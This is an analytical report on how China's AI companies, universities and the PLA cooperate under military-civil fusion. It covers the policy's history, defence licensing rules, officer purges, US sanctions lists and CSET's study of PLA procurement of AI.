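# How well China's AI companies, universities and military work together, and what this does to the pace of AI progress

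## The three sectors and the policy meant to join them

Different institutions run China's artificial-intelligence (AI) companies, its universities and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Chinese Communist Party has wanted them to share more since the late 1970s. Its best-known attempt is military-civil fusion, a policy of joining the defence and civilian economies so that technology, people and money move between them. This matters for AI because China's strongest models come from commercial companies and much of its research happens in universities and state institutes, while the PLA has for decades bought mainly from state-owned arms makers. Analysts disagree about how well these sectors cooperate, and therefore about how soon the PLA will have capable AI and whether China's AI effort as a whole moves more slowly than it could.

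### Who the organisations are and whom they answer to

Six kinds of organisation make up the three sectors, and below the Party's top leadership they do not share a boss.

| Organisations | Examples | Answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI developers | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, iFlytek | Owners and investors; civilian regulators |
| Civilian universities | Tsinghua, Peking, Zhejiang | Education ministry; for many others, local governments |
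| Seven Sons of National Defence | Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Institute of Automation, Institute of Computing Technology | State Council (China's cabinet) |
| Defence conglomerates | CETC, NORINCO, CASC | State Council agencies that own and regulate them |
| The PLA and its academies | Academy of Military Sciences, National University of Defense Technology | Central Military Commission |

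*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts seven leading Chinese developers of advanced models: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are internet giants that built AI teams inside existing businesses. The other four are younger firms whose main product is the model itself. iFlytek is an older speech-recognition company from Hefei that has long sold to public bodies such as schools and courts. Many of these developers publish open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models and run them on their own machines.

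RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) credits private technology firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI, but also describes Beijing's support: an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, a national network for pooling computing power, and state-backed laboratories in several cities.

Research is spread more widely. The Seven Sons are universities with long ties to the arms industry, and some build military hardware themselves. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, runs one of the country's main centres for military drones. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large network of state institutes, does both civilian and military work. Its Institute of Automation does general AI research and also built a wargaming platform. Civilian universities have closer ties to business, and Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua.

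The defence conglomerates are the PLA's traditional suppliers. CETC makes radar and electronics, NORINCO land weapons, and CASC rockets and missiles. The PLA also does its own research. Its Academy of Military Sciences has an institute with centres for AI and for unmanned systems, and the institute has been hiring civilians, according to *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress.

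The PLA, in the last line of the table, answers to the Party rather than to the civilian government. It does so through the Central Military Commission, whose chair is typically also the Party's general secretary, as Lee (2023) explains in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a study for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg. Xi Jinping holds both posts. So an education official cannot order a navy laboratory to share its data with a university, and an admiral has no authority over the university. Unless the Party leadership settles the matter, both sides need their own reasons to cooperate.

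### Why the PLA wants civilian AI

The PLA calls bringing AI into its weapons, command and logistics "intelligentization". The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes this as the last of three overlapping phases of modernisation. The PLA first mechanises, then connects its platforms and sensors through digital networks, and then uses AI to automate operations and decisions. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government's main planning document, Chinese leaders still promise to advance all three phases at once.

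According to Lee, China's official goals for the PLA are "full modernization" by 2035 and a "world class military" by 2050. In its 2019 defence white paper, Beijing admitted that the PLA was far behind the global technological frontier and that adversaries might surprise it. One senior PLA technology official has suggested, more hopefully, that AI might let China overtake stronger militaries "on the curve".

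Kania describes military-civil fusion as a reaction to commercial firms replacing states as the main source of innovation, which means that a military relying only on its own laboratories and traditional suppliers will tend to lag.

### From Deng to Xi

The idea is much older than the AI boom. A lexicon from the US Air Force's Air University (2021) lists related Chinese terms for it, and Air University notes that each generation of Party leaders has promoted its own version.

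Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*) in 1978. He encouraged the state's arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, mainly to help the wider economy and make the defence sector less wasteful, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Specialists call this "spin-off". Today's policy mainly aims for the reverse, "spin-on", in which civilian technology enters military use. Spin-on has become the more important of the two as commercial firms have pulled ahead.

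Hu Jintao introduced the newer phrase, military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), at the Party Congress of 2007. The change from "combine" to "fuse" was deliberate. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* describes the older policy as a limited joining of two sectors, and the newer one as broad coordination meant to benefit both. It also counts four uses of the phrase in the Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 and ten in the next.

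Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy, apparently in March 2015, when he called for its deep implementation at the annual parliamentary session. In 2017 the Party created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development with Xi as its director, and commissions in all the provinces followed. The Party added the strategy to its charter that October.

The new commission was a response to the failure of earlier efforts, which Kania says were held back by too little coordination at the top, a military industry that stayed mostly closed to newcomers, and too little sharing of resources. A commission under Xi could in principle settle disputes that no ministry or general could settle alone. Other bodies worked on the remaining problems. The PLA's equipment department had already opened a website in 2015 to advertise what it wanted to buy. In 2017 another PLA body set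 up a small unit in Shenzhen to find commercial technology quickly, probably imitating the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Governments also announced large investment funds, one with about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) in its first round, though Kania warns that the sums announced may not match the sums invested.

McFaul and colleagues reduce the policy's aims to two. Beijing wants the PLA to draw on the technology and resources of the whole economy, and it wants civilian firms to compete for defence contracts so that the established suppliers have to improve.

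Neither aim amounts to a general duty to share technology with the military, although American officials came to describe the policy that way. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Kania gives a more careful account, in which the Party could certainly force a particular company to transfer technology, but this is unlikely to work as a routine method across an economy, and Chinese policy has concentrated on incentives and reform.

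### A policy under a new name

Chinese officials now say "military-civil fusion" far less than they did. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in *The Diplomat*, traces the term's disappearance. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and it was missing from the outlines of the 2021 and 2026 Five-Year Plans. The Trump administration had already cited the policy in 2020 when it barred some Chinese students and researchers and restricted American investment in companies that support the PLA. Chinese companies also became more guarded, and The Wire China (2024) found listed firms obscuring the name of a state-run fund that invests in dual-use technology.

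Officials now prefer the phrase "integrated national strategic system", often adding "and capabilities". Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, traces it to a 2017 speech by Xi to the fusion commission. Cheung searched major state media and the defence ministry's website and found fewer than 20 mentions a year on average from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023. The jump came after Xi told military delegates in March 2023 to integrate "strategic layouts, resources and strengths in all areas", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing integrated national strategies, strategic capabilities* (2023). The newer concept is broader than military-civil fusion, covering national reserves, infrastructure and preparation for war as well as technology.

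Most analysts who have looked at the change think the policy's aims survived it. The organisations survived too. Cheung cites a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University who says the fusion commission is in charge of the new system, and *The Staged Death* points to provincial fusion offices still operating in 2025. The Party charter still named the fusion strategy after its 2022 revision.

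The 2026 plan is probably the better evidence, because it shows what Beijing is willing to promise in public. In Euclera's English translation, chapter 56 commits the government to coordinating military and civilian planning, making technical standards compatible, and improving "the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian side. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang treats the chapter as military-civil fusion without the label, and notes that its "green channels" for civilian technology are new to the plans of the Xi era.

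So there is a strong case that the policy's purpose has continued, but the reason the term vanished is less certain. Cheung and *The Staged Death* both blame foreign criticism, which fits the timing, while McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear. None of this shows that the policy works. An office can stay open and do very little, and if Beijing is hiding its activity, outsiders will struggle to see either success or failure.

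### What would count as integration

Two sectors are integrated to the extent that useful things regularly pass between them and let the receiving side do something it otherwise could not, or do it sooner. Measuring the degree of integration is more useful than testing for "fusion", which describes an end state that China does not claim to have reached.

There are three links between the sectors: company–military, university–military and company–university. A single grade for all three would hide the differences between them, since one can be strong while the others are weak. A university might train half the engineers at an AI company and have nothing to do with the PLA, and an arms laboratory might work closely with one of the Seven Sons but have no contact with DeepSeek.

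Five things can pass along a link:

- **Products**: a model, a drone or a software licence.
- **People**: graduates who take jobs on the other side, or engineers on loan.
- **Data**: sonar recordings, say, which a navy has and a company does not.
- **Computing power**: chips, or time on somebody else's cluster.
- **Priorities**: one side's needs shaping what the other side works on.

Products are the easiest of the five to move and the easiest for outsiders to count. Priorities are the hardest on both scores.

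When the PLA buys a finished product, its relationship with the seller may end there, whereas in joint development the two sides share data, staff, computing power or goals. A laboratory in Qingdao is a clear case of joint development. A civilian marine-science centre and the navy's Submarine Academy founded it together in 2016, a rear admiral has led it, and *The Staged Death* describes its staff fitting underwater gliders with acoustic sensors to hunt submarines. A PLA hospital that orders a server with an open-weight model already installed is only buying. The model's developer may never hear about the order, and learns nothing from the sale about what military users need. A long list of purchases is therefore weak evidence of joint development, and a short list of joint projects does not prove much either, because the most sensitive ones are secret.

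Kania expects military-civil fusion to fall short of the seamless system the Party wants, but says in the same testimony that its scope and scale will probably exceed those of comparable American efforts. People who call the policy a failure are often comparing it with Beijing's rhetoric, while those who call it a threat are comparing it with what the United States does.

Analysts hold three broad positions on how well these sectors work together. Some see a whole-of-nation system that already works. CNAS writes that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", and in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which Daily Sabah's *Soldiers without uniforms* connects to a fusion the Chinese state mandates. Others see a goal that institutions keep blocking, through supplier licensing among other things. Tang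 takes the return of the same goals in plan after plan as a sign that earlier reforms disappointed. A more recent position is that the links between sectors matter less than they did, because anyone can now download a strong model. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a US congressional report describes the PLA exploring models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on isolated internal networks, which open weights make possible without the developers' help. A military unit that downloads a model still has to find its own chips, data and engineers, and much of the disagreement among the three camps is about how much this hinders the PLA.

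## Rules and organisations that keep the sectors apart

Several civilian and military bodies have to approve a private company before it can supply weapons or military equipment in China. In an official text that CSET translated, Chinese authorities say the State Council and the PLA review companies "from different administration perspectives". Officials have merged or dropped some of these reviews since 2017.

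### One company's route to a contract

A private firm that wants to sell the PLA software for a weapon system, such as a program that finds vehicles in drone footage, may need the four approvals described in Hamamoto (2026), *What Are China's "Four Military Certifications" (军工四证)?* Hamamoto's employer sells export-screening software, and the guide is meant to help Japanese exporters recognise military suppliers, but it cites the regulations and law firms' summaries. SASTIND, the civilian agency in charge of the arms industry, is the regulator that appears most often.

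| Step | Who decides | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality certificate | SASTIND with the PLA's equipment departments | Part of supplier registration since October 2017; still separate for subcontractors |
| Secrecy clearance | A joint national committee for top-secret work; provincial secrecy bureaus for the rest | Two grades instead of three since July 2021 |
| Production licence | SASTIND for the more important items; provincial offices for the others | List of licensed items cut from 755 to 285 in 2018 |
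| Supplier registration | The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department | Includes the quality check; joint reviews with the licence |
| Bidding | The PLA unit that is buying | More notices online since 2015 |

The quality certificate, a military edition of the ISO 9001 standard that ordinary manufacturers use, is the easiest of these to get. Secrecy clearance is probably the hardest for an AI company. The firm may not have direct investors from abroad, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, and foreigners may hold at most 20 percent of it indirectly. Its directors, senior managers and staff on classified work must hold only Chinese nationality, and may not have permanent residence abroad or a spouse from outside the mainland.

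An old arms plant can meet these conditions more easily than a start-up can. If the Hangzhou firm had taken money from a foreign venture fund, it would have to buy the fund out or do its defence work through a separate company with few foreign shareholders. This problem does arise, because Lee describes prominent Chinese AI chip start-ups that took significant investment from abroad. Alibaba and Baidu have shares trading in New York, so their parent companies presumably could not get clearance.

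The firm needs the clearance before it can get a production licence, but it may not need a licence. Basic research is exempt, and the authorities have shortened the list of licensed items twice, by about two-thirds in 2015 and by another 62 percent in 2018. The second cut removed many components and much general military electronics. The list is not public, so the firm would have to ask the local defence-industry office whether its product is on it. In another official text that CSET translated, Chinese authorities call for the scope of licensing to be "announced to the public", which evidently has not happened in full.

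Only companies that deliver directly to the military need to register as suppliers. Our firm could avoid registering by selling its software to a conglomerate such as CETC, which would build it into a larger system. This is a much easier way into defence work, but it puts the conglomerate between the firm and the people who will use the software.

These rules cover weapons and equipment. Lighter rules presumably cover ordinary office technology, such as a server for a PLA hospital. The licensing system therefore probably hinders joint development of military AI much more than it hinders buying commercial products.

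Once the firm has its approvals, it can bid. Liao and Arostegui (2026), two specialists at the US Army War College, write in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* that development normally takes three years for key projects and two for general ones. The PLA does not publish its purchasing timelines, and it releases almost nothing about whether contractors delivered. Even if a three-year project runs on schedule, a model that was among the best available at the start will be badly out of date by the end.

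If the firm wins, a military representative will supervise its work. Representatives were traditionally officers, but the PLA was short of people with the technical skills. By 2022, about 80 percent of representatives were civilians on contract. Many came straight from private companies and knew little about military procedure. Liao and Arostegui think the weakness is worst at private firms, which have less influence than the state-owned groups and do not fully understand the military's rules.

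The regulations don't show how well any of this works in practice. The production licence and the supplier registration each last five years, but the rules don't show how many months a firm waits for them, what it spends on secure offices and cleared staff, or how often officials reject applicants. Those figures would matter more than the number of certificates, because four reviews by a patient provincial office could be easier to pass than a single review by a nervous one.

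### The conglomerates' hold on large programmes

The Hangzhou firm competes with some of the most powerful companies in China. According to Liao and Arostegui, ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the arms industry and have privileged access to state finance and political backing. Their executives hold the rank of vice-minister, which gives them influence over the officials who are supposed to hold them to account. The resulting contracts often have vague specifications, weak performance targets and flexible delivery dates.

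The conglomerates also do their own AI research. Lee describes CETC as an apparent leader in controlling drone swarms. An institute founded by the shipbuilder CSIC has claimed that its AI laid out a warship's electrical system in a day, a job that would have taken human designers 300 times as long. A conglomerate with laboratories like these has little reason to give the most interesting part of a programme to an outsider, even one with a better model.

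Liao and Arostegui blame this dominance for inefficiency, and mention slow progress on engines for the J-20 stealth fighter. They cite a 2024 CSIS study of Chinese companies among the world's 500 largest, in which state-owned companies earned 1.2 percent on their assets and private ones 3.2 percent. That comparison covers state-owned companies in general, so it is only weak evidence about arms makers. One would also expect companies with political duties to earn low profits, whether or not their technology is good.

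The conglomerates do sometimes work with the big technology companies. Lee cites a joint venture between Alibaba and NORINCO that offers satellite positioning and data services. Also, many apparently private suppliers in sensitive fields are subsidiaries of the conglomerates. In 2024 China Far East International Tendering, a contractor that presented itself as civilian but belonged to CETC, was implicated in a major leak of classified information while acting as a purchasing agent for a PLA unit.

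### Prices, secrets and patents

Defence work in China is not especially profitable at the moment, even for established companies. China Galaxy Securities' *整体业绩符合预期，“十五五”多领域掘金* (2025), a stockbroker's review of the sector, covers listed defence companies except one large aircraft maker. Their revenue rose 5 percent in the first nine months of 2025, to 389 billion yuan, but their profit fell 12 percent, to 19 billion, or about 5 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. The broker blames price cuts and a rush to finish deliveries before the end of the Five-Year Plan.

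The pressure on prices is partly deliberate. Liao and Arostegui list pricing rules for civilian contractors, meant to standardise how the PLA buys, among the reforms of the past decade. In February 2025 Xi signed revised regulations on military equipment research. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), they cover cost management as well as quality and confidentiality, and make low cost one of the goals. Tighter cost control is sensible for a buyer with a corruption problem, but it is awkward for AI developers because most of their spending on research and computing comes before any particular order and is hard to assign to one. A buyer that sets prices from the cost of each item will tend to undervalue software.

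Secrecy also makes it hard for a company to use the benefits of military work elsewhere. A company that trains a model on classified sonar recordings cannot put that model in its commercial product, show it to other customers, or publish the work to attract researchers. Weak protection of intellectual property also keeps private firms away, according to Liao and Arostegui, because a newcomer has to worry about losing control of the technology it brings in.

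Secrecy also makes it harder for the PLA to get AI tools. According to a Chinese assessment that Lee cites, in 2018 the PLA lacked the tools to process the large volume of surveillance data it was already collecting. Commercial AI companies are an obvious source of such tools, but they need realistic data to build them. China's general data regulations do not cover the PLA, so civilian rules on sharing data do not determine what a navy laboratory may release to a contractor. Unless someone senior takes responsibility, the officer in charge is safer refusing to release data.

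### Two chains of command

The bodies that run military-civil fusion are themselves split between the civilian ministries and the Central Military Commission. On the civilian side, Kania lists SASTIND and an office in the industry ministry. On the military side, she lists a fusion bureau in the Central Military Commission's planning department, a joint fund under its Equipment Development Department and an office under its Science and Technology Commission. Xi's fusion commission sits above them all. Kania finds it hard to tell how well these bodies coordinate.

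A national law could set out who decides what when the sectors work together. A draft Military-Civil Fusion Development Law has circulated since 2018, but the government has published neither the draft nor the strategy outline of the same year. Provincial officials may well have instructions that outsiders cannot see, so the missing texts do not prove that nobody is in charge. The lack of published texts is more of a problem for private companies, which have to guess at their rights if a deal goes wrong.

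The two sides do cooperate where they choose to. In 2018 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences agreed to do joint research and train people together, and the Tianjin city government set up an AI centre that has a partnership with the military academy. On a smaller scale, joint reviews of production licences and supplier registrations require SASTIND and the military's equipment departments to examine the same applicant together. Kania says it is harder to judge what the research agreements achieved than to establish that they were signed.

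### Reorganisations and purges

The PLA has also been a difficult customer because it keeps reorganising. In 2016 it dissolved the General Armaments Department, which had run research, development and purchasing and had a reputation for corruption. New departments under the Central Military Commission took over its work, and the individual services began to run their own acquisitions. The Science and Technology Commission began reporting directly to the Central Military Commission.

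The same round of reforms produced the Strategic Support Force, which combined the PLA's space, cyber and electronic-warfare units. It was a natural customer for AI, and Kania notes that it worked with space and cybersecurity companies on talent and training. In 2024 the PLA split it into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. Companies that knew the old force's buyers had to start again with new organisations, though many of the same people probably worked in them. By February 2026 the Cyberspace Force was running its own purchasing, and that month it banned an AI supplier, 100 Trust, for falsifying bid documents.

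The purges of senior officers have been more dramatic. A CSIS (2026) database lists the generals, lieutenant generals and naval equivalents whom Xi has removed since 2022 or who have disappeared from view. It contained 101 names when last updated on 20 February 2026. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) divides them into 36 officers who were officially purged and 65 who missed meetings they should have attended. It is less certain that the 65 were purged. One theatre commander vanished, reappeared and was then replaced.

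The PLA has lost many of its senior leaders. Of 52 key posts that CSIS examined, 11 had a permanent holder in February and another 23 had an acting one. The best-known of those removed are Zhang Youxia, former senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, former chief of its joint staff. The Party expelled both in September 2026, accusing them of disloyalty and corruption (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026).

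Many of the cases involve procurement. All four past commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, have been purged, and Lin and colleagues treat an investigation into its purchasing since 2015 as a major cause. Li Shangfu, who lost his post as defence minister within months, had previously run the Equipment Development Department, which registers suppliers. In August 2026 Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, which draws on Reuters, described a new campaign asking the public for tips about the Rocket Force's contracts, including those for food and medical equipment.

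Analysts disagree about the motive and the effect. China Leadership Monitor (2026) examined the officers' careers and concluded that Xi mostly wants to clean up the corruption-prone parts of the PLA, but has probably delayed his own plans by leaving posts empty or filling them with less experienced people. Lin and colleagues find that daily operations have continued much as before, though large exercises show some sign of trouble. Neither study measures AI projects. Officers who have seen colleagues imprisoned over contracts might well avoid unfamiliar suppliers, which would hurt newcomers more than CETC.

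The purges could also have helped private firms. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), reprinted from *The Diplomat*, argues that the purges broke up the old relationships between buyers and state-owned suppliers, so that quick private firms now have an advantage. It points out that notices for work with DeepSeek's models multiplied during 2025, while the purge was getting worse. This shows that purges and AI purchases can coexist, but it is weaker evidence that one caused the other, since DeepSeek's models would have attracted buyers in any case.

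### What companies risk by taking defence work

For a large technology company, the rewards have been modest. Zhou's *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies* describes a round in which the PLA invited private firms into research projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan ($870 million) in total. Many private suppliers have only made supporting parts, which are even smaller jobs. Payment can also be slow, though a conglomerate can wait for its money more easily than a start-up. The listed defence companies in the China Galaxy review were owed more money in 2025 than at the start of the year and had 14 percent more unsold stock. The broker also expected orders to be sluggish until each service settled its plans for the next five years.

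American sanctions can cost a company far more than a small military contract brings in. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that need special permission to receive American-controlled technology, which can include advanced AI chips. A company that depends on foreign chips or software has good reason to stay off the list. But the list is not limited to arms suppliers, and Lee notes that many of the Chinese AI firms Washington has targeted mainly serve civilian markets.

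The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, called the 1260H list after the section of law that created it, does not block trade. Fortune (2026) describes few immediate legal effects, but the Pentagon increasingly uses the list to keep companies out of its contracts and research funding, and a listing is also a warning to investors. From 30 June 2027 the Pentagon may not buy any goods or services that listed companies produce, according to Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Control And Government Procurement Restrictions On Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

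On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 names to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and removed 10. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). All three said there was no basis for the decision, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Alibaba sued the department, and its spokesperson said the company was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026).

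The legal test for classifying a company as a Chinese military affiliate is broad. A company meets it by being affiliated with certain Chinese government bodies or by contributing to the defence industry through military-civil fusion. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) reports that the Pentagon considers Alibaba indirectly affiliated with the agency that owns China's state companies, and a contributor to military-civil fusion because of its ties to the industry ministry. Alibaba answers that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to follow Chinese law.

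More serious allegations came in November 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a White House memo, summarised by Asia Times, claiming that Alibaba gave the PLA customer data and told it about unpatched software flaws. Alibaba rejected the claims. If the memo is right, the link between company and military is closer than any public contract shows. But if the case against Alibaba rests mainly on its ties to ministries, it is weak evidence of military work, because every large Chinese technology company has such ties.

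The courts may not settle the question. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), judges review these decisions deferentially, and the Pentagon has so far defended them successfully. Alibaba has won a narrower ruling on a new rule that stops the Pentagon from contracting with firms that employ a listed company's lobbyists. All of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew, but in July a judge told the Pentagon not to apply the rule to Alibaba for the time being, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*.

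American lists probably deter companies with a lot of foreign business from working with the PLA. Alibaba says it is "the principal gateway to the Chinese market" for many American firms, and a listing could harm all of those relationships. But investors reacted calmly to the announcement in June. Alibaba's American shares fell by 1 percent that day, Baidu's by 2.1 percent and BYD's by 0.7 percent.

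The deterrent also weakens each time Washington lists a company for its affiliations, because a company that expects to be listed whatever it does gains little by refusing military contracts. A small firm with no foreign customers has little to lose from being listed, and the *Diplomat* article points out that its owner can close it and register a new one. The same article argues that chip controls push AI firms towards Chinese chips and state-controlled computing, which gives them a reason to prove their loyalty through military work. This is plausible for the integrators it describes. Companies like Alibaba may find it safer to work with the PLA quietly or through intermediaries, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from not working with it at all.

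### How far the barriers have come down

Kania considers China's measures to admit new firms potentially important, and a fair amount of evidence now shows that private firms have used them. By 2022 the government had more than 30 industrial bases offering tax breaks and subsidies to civilian companies that joined the defence supply chain. The PLA's Shenzhen unit for finding commercial technology quickly has opened branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. Its projects, which have included drone swarms, usually have short deadlines, so at least some companies avoid the two- and three-year cycles. Grevatt's *China launches ‘deregulation trial’ for private sector defence contractors* reported a further round of reform under the Five-Year Plan for 2021–25.

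The number of suppliers has also grown. By 2019 only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval to supply the military, a tiny share of Chinese industry according to Liao and Arostegui, who add that the number has since risen. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, reports that the number of listed companies that moved into defence work from the civilian side rose from 25 in 2014 to 143 in 2024, partly because of lower entry requirements. The figures come from AVIC Securities, a broker belonging to one of the ten conglomerates. Some of the increase may only reflect more companies joining the stock market, but that alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold rise. Private firms have also won a large share of the PLA's published AI contracts.

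The sources disagree more about what the newcomers are allowed to do. *Xinmin Weekly* reports that private firms are moving up from parts to whole systems, and that a few now lead projects. Liao and Arostegui still see limited private participation outside a few giants such as Huawei and ZTE, and when the PLA opened its 6 billion yuan of projects, analysts told Zhou that a lack of trust remained a problem. Both accounts could be accurate, since hundreds of companies can enter an industry this large without taking over a major weapons programme from an established firm. Lee cites an estimate by Cheung that military-civil fusion aims, in the long term, to reach 70 to 80 percent of the integration that the United States already has.

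## What the military's procurement records show

The PLA publishes notices for some of what it buys. A request for proposal describes what a military unit wants and invites bids, and an award notice names the winner and often the price. Researchers at CSET have used these notices for the three main studies of who sells AI to the Chinese military. The studies cover awards from 2023 and 2024, requests from the same two years, and a batch of contracts from 2020.

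### How CSET found the AI contracts

For the study of awards, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The buyer was usually a PLA unit and occasionally a defence conglomerate. Most notices announce the result of a competition and list up to three bidders. The rest announce sole-source purchases, in which a unit buys from one supplier without a competition.

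The PLA posts far more procurement notices than a small team can read, so the researchers used software to sort them. They first searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm", then checked the project titles against one list of words that suggest AI and another of words that suggest something else, such as "canteen" and "surgery". Separately, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, whether each notice fitted a definition of AI-related purchases. The team accepted the answer if the keywords and the model agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. The same model then extracted the price, the winner and the bidders. The team checked some of the model's work by hand but gives no error rate.

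This is a sensible way to handle thousands of documents, but it defines AI very broadly. The words that mark a title as AI-related include "data", "software", "server" and "simulation", and the definition covers anything that "may involve" AI, including drones and data collection. It excludes medical systems, so a PLA hospital's order for a server running a language model would not count.

The number of AI-related tenders found depends heavily on the search method. Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 for its report *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025). Using keywords for "smart" and "intelligence", it flagged only 1,617 tenders. CSET used a broader search and found more than 9,000 AI-related requests from just two years. Neither number measures the size of the PLA's AI effort, and the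 two shouldn't be compared.

CSET found that 3,789 organisations bid for the 2,857 contracts and 1,560 won at least one. It then looked closely at the 439 that had won two or more. Many of these were subsidiaries, and crediting their contracts to the parent organisation reduced the number to 338. Without this step, CETC, which has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, would have appeared as many mid-sized suppliers.

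The number of awards is growing. CSET counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, not the 16 percent it reports. The value of the awards rose by only 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the average award shrank slightly. CSET does not compare the full years because it is missing some contracts from the first four months of 2023. January to April of both years together had only 569 notices, but they were worth about $190 million, so a few large awards probably have a large effect on the totals.

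### Many contracts, much less money

CSET sorted the 338 repeat winners into three groups. State-owned enterprises are companies that report being owned by the state. Research institutions are universities and institutes that no state-owned company oversees. Nontraditional vendors are companies that do not report any state ownership.

| | State-owned enterprises | Nontraditional vendors | Research institutions |
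|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40 | 243 | 55 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 764 | 423 |
| Disclosed value | $242.9m | $100.8m | $43.4m |
| Share of disclosed value | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Average disclosed contract | $747,340 | $170,048 | $161,438 |

The state firms won an estimated 410 contracts. Dividing their $242.9 million total by their average contract value gives 325 contracts with published prices, and the other 21 percent of their notices had no price.

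Nontraditional vendors were 72 percent of the repeat winners and won almost half of the contracts, but their disclosed contracts were worth only $100.8 million, or 26 percent of the three groups' total of $387.1 million. State firms won about a quarter of the contracts and 63 percent of the money, because their average contract was more than four times as large as the nontraditional vendors'.

Two gaps in the data could change this result. The first is that many notices lack a price, including 36 percent of those for research institutions and a little over 20 percent of those for the other two groups. If each unpriced contract were worth its group's average, the nontraditional vendors' share would still be about 26 percent.

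The more serious gap is that CSET did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won a single contract, which account for about $148 million of the $535.5 million in the dataset. Nontraditional vendors would have 47 percent of the disclosed money if all of these organisations were nontraditional, and 19 percent if none were. Most of them are probably small private companies, so the true figure may well be above 26 percent, though still less than half.

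Traditional vendors make up an even larger share of the organisations with the most contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned firms or research institutes with defence ties. CETC won 90 contracts, and four other conglomerates (CASC, NORINCO, the shipbuilder CSSC and the aircraft maker AVIC) won at least 26 each. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more. The conglomerates' in-house research institutes alone won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors received combined. One of CETC's institutes, in Nanjing, won a $5.1 million contract to build a big-data information system. PIESAT, a satellite-data company and one of the most successful nontraditional vendors, won a $572,622 contract for a data-analysis and AI system.

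Contract value is also an imperfect guide to importance. A large contract may pay mostly for hardware and installation, while a small software contract could change how a unit works, especially if the supplier builds on a model that is free to download. The number of contracts is probably the better measure of how open the market is to newcomers. Contract value better indicates whom the PLA trusts with big projects, and there the old suppliers are clearly ahead.

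### Who the nontraditional vendors are

Most of these companies are young and small. Two-thirds of them started after 2010, and 73 started between 2015 and 2017. CSET found that 214 of the 338 organisations are firms with less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount that shareholders have promised to invest. All but six of those firms are nontraditional vendors.

Beijing has 73 of the nontraditional vendors, and Guangdong, which has not been a traditional centre of the arms industry, has 16. But Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters, has only five repeat winners of any kind. The typical nontraditional vendor in these records specialises in drones, simulation, speech or data analysis, and does not train China's best general-purpose models.

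Chengdu JOUAV makes drones that take off vertically. It won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment, which CSET counts as AI. iFlytek Digital won contracts for a speech and translation system and a decision-support system. Beijing SOUVI sells drone control and image processing, and Xi'an Lyncon says its military drones can fly in swarms.

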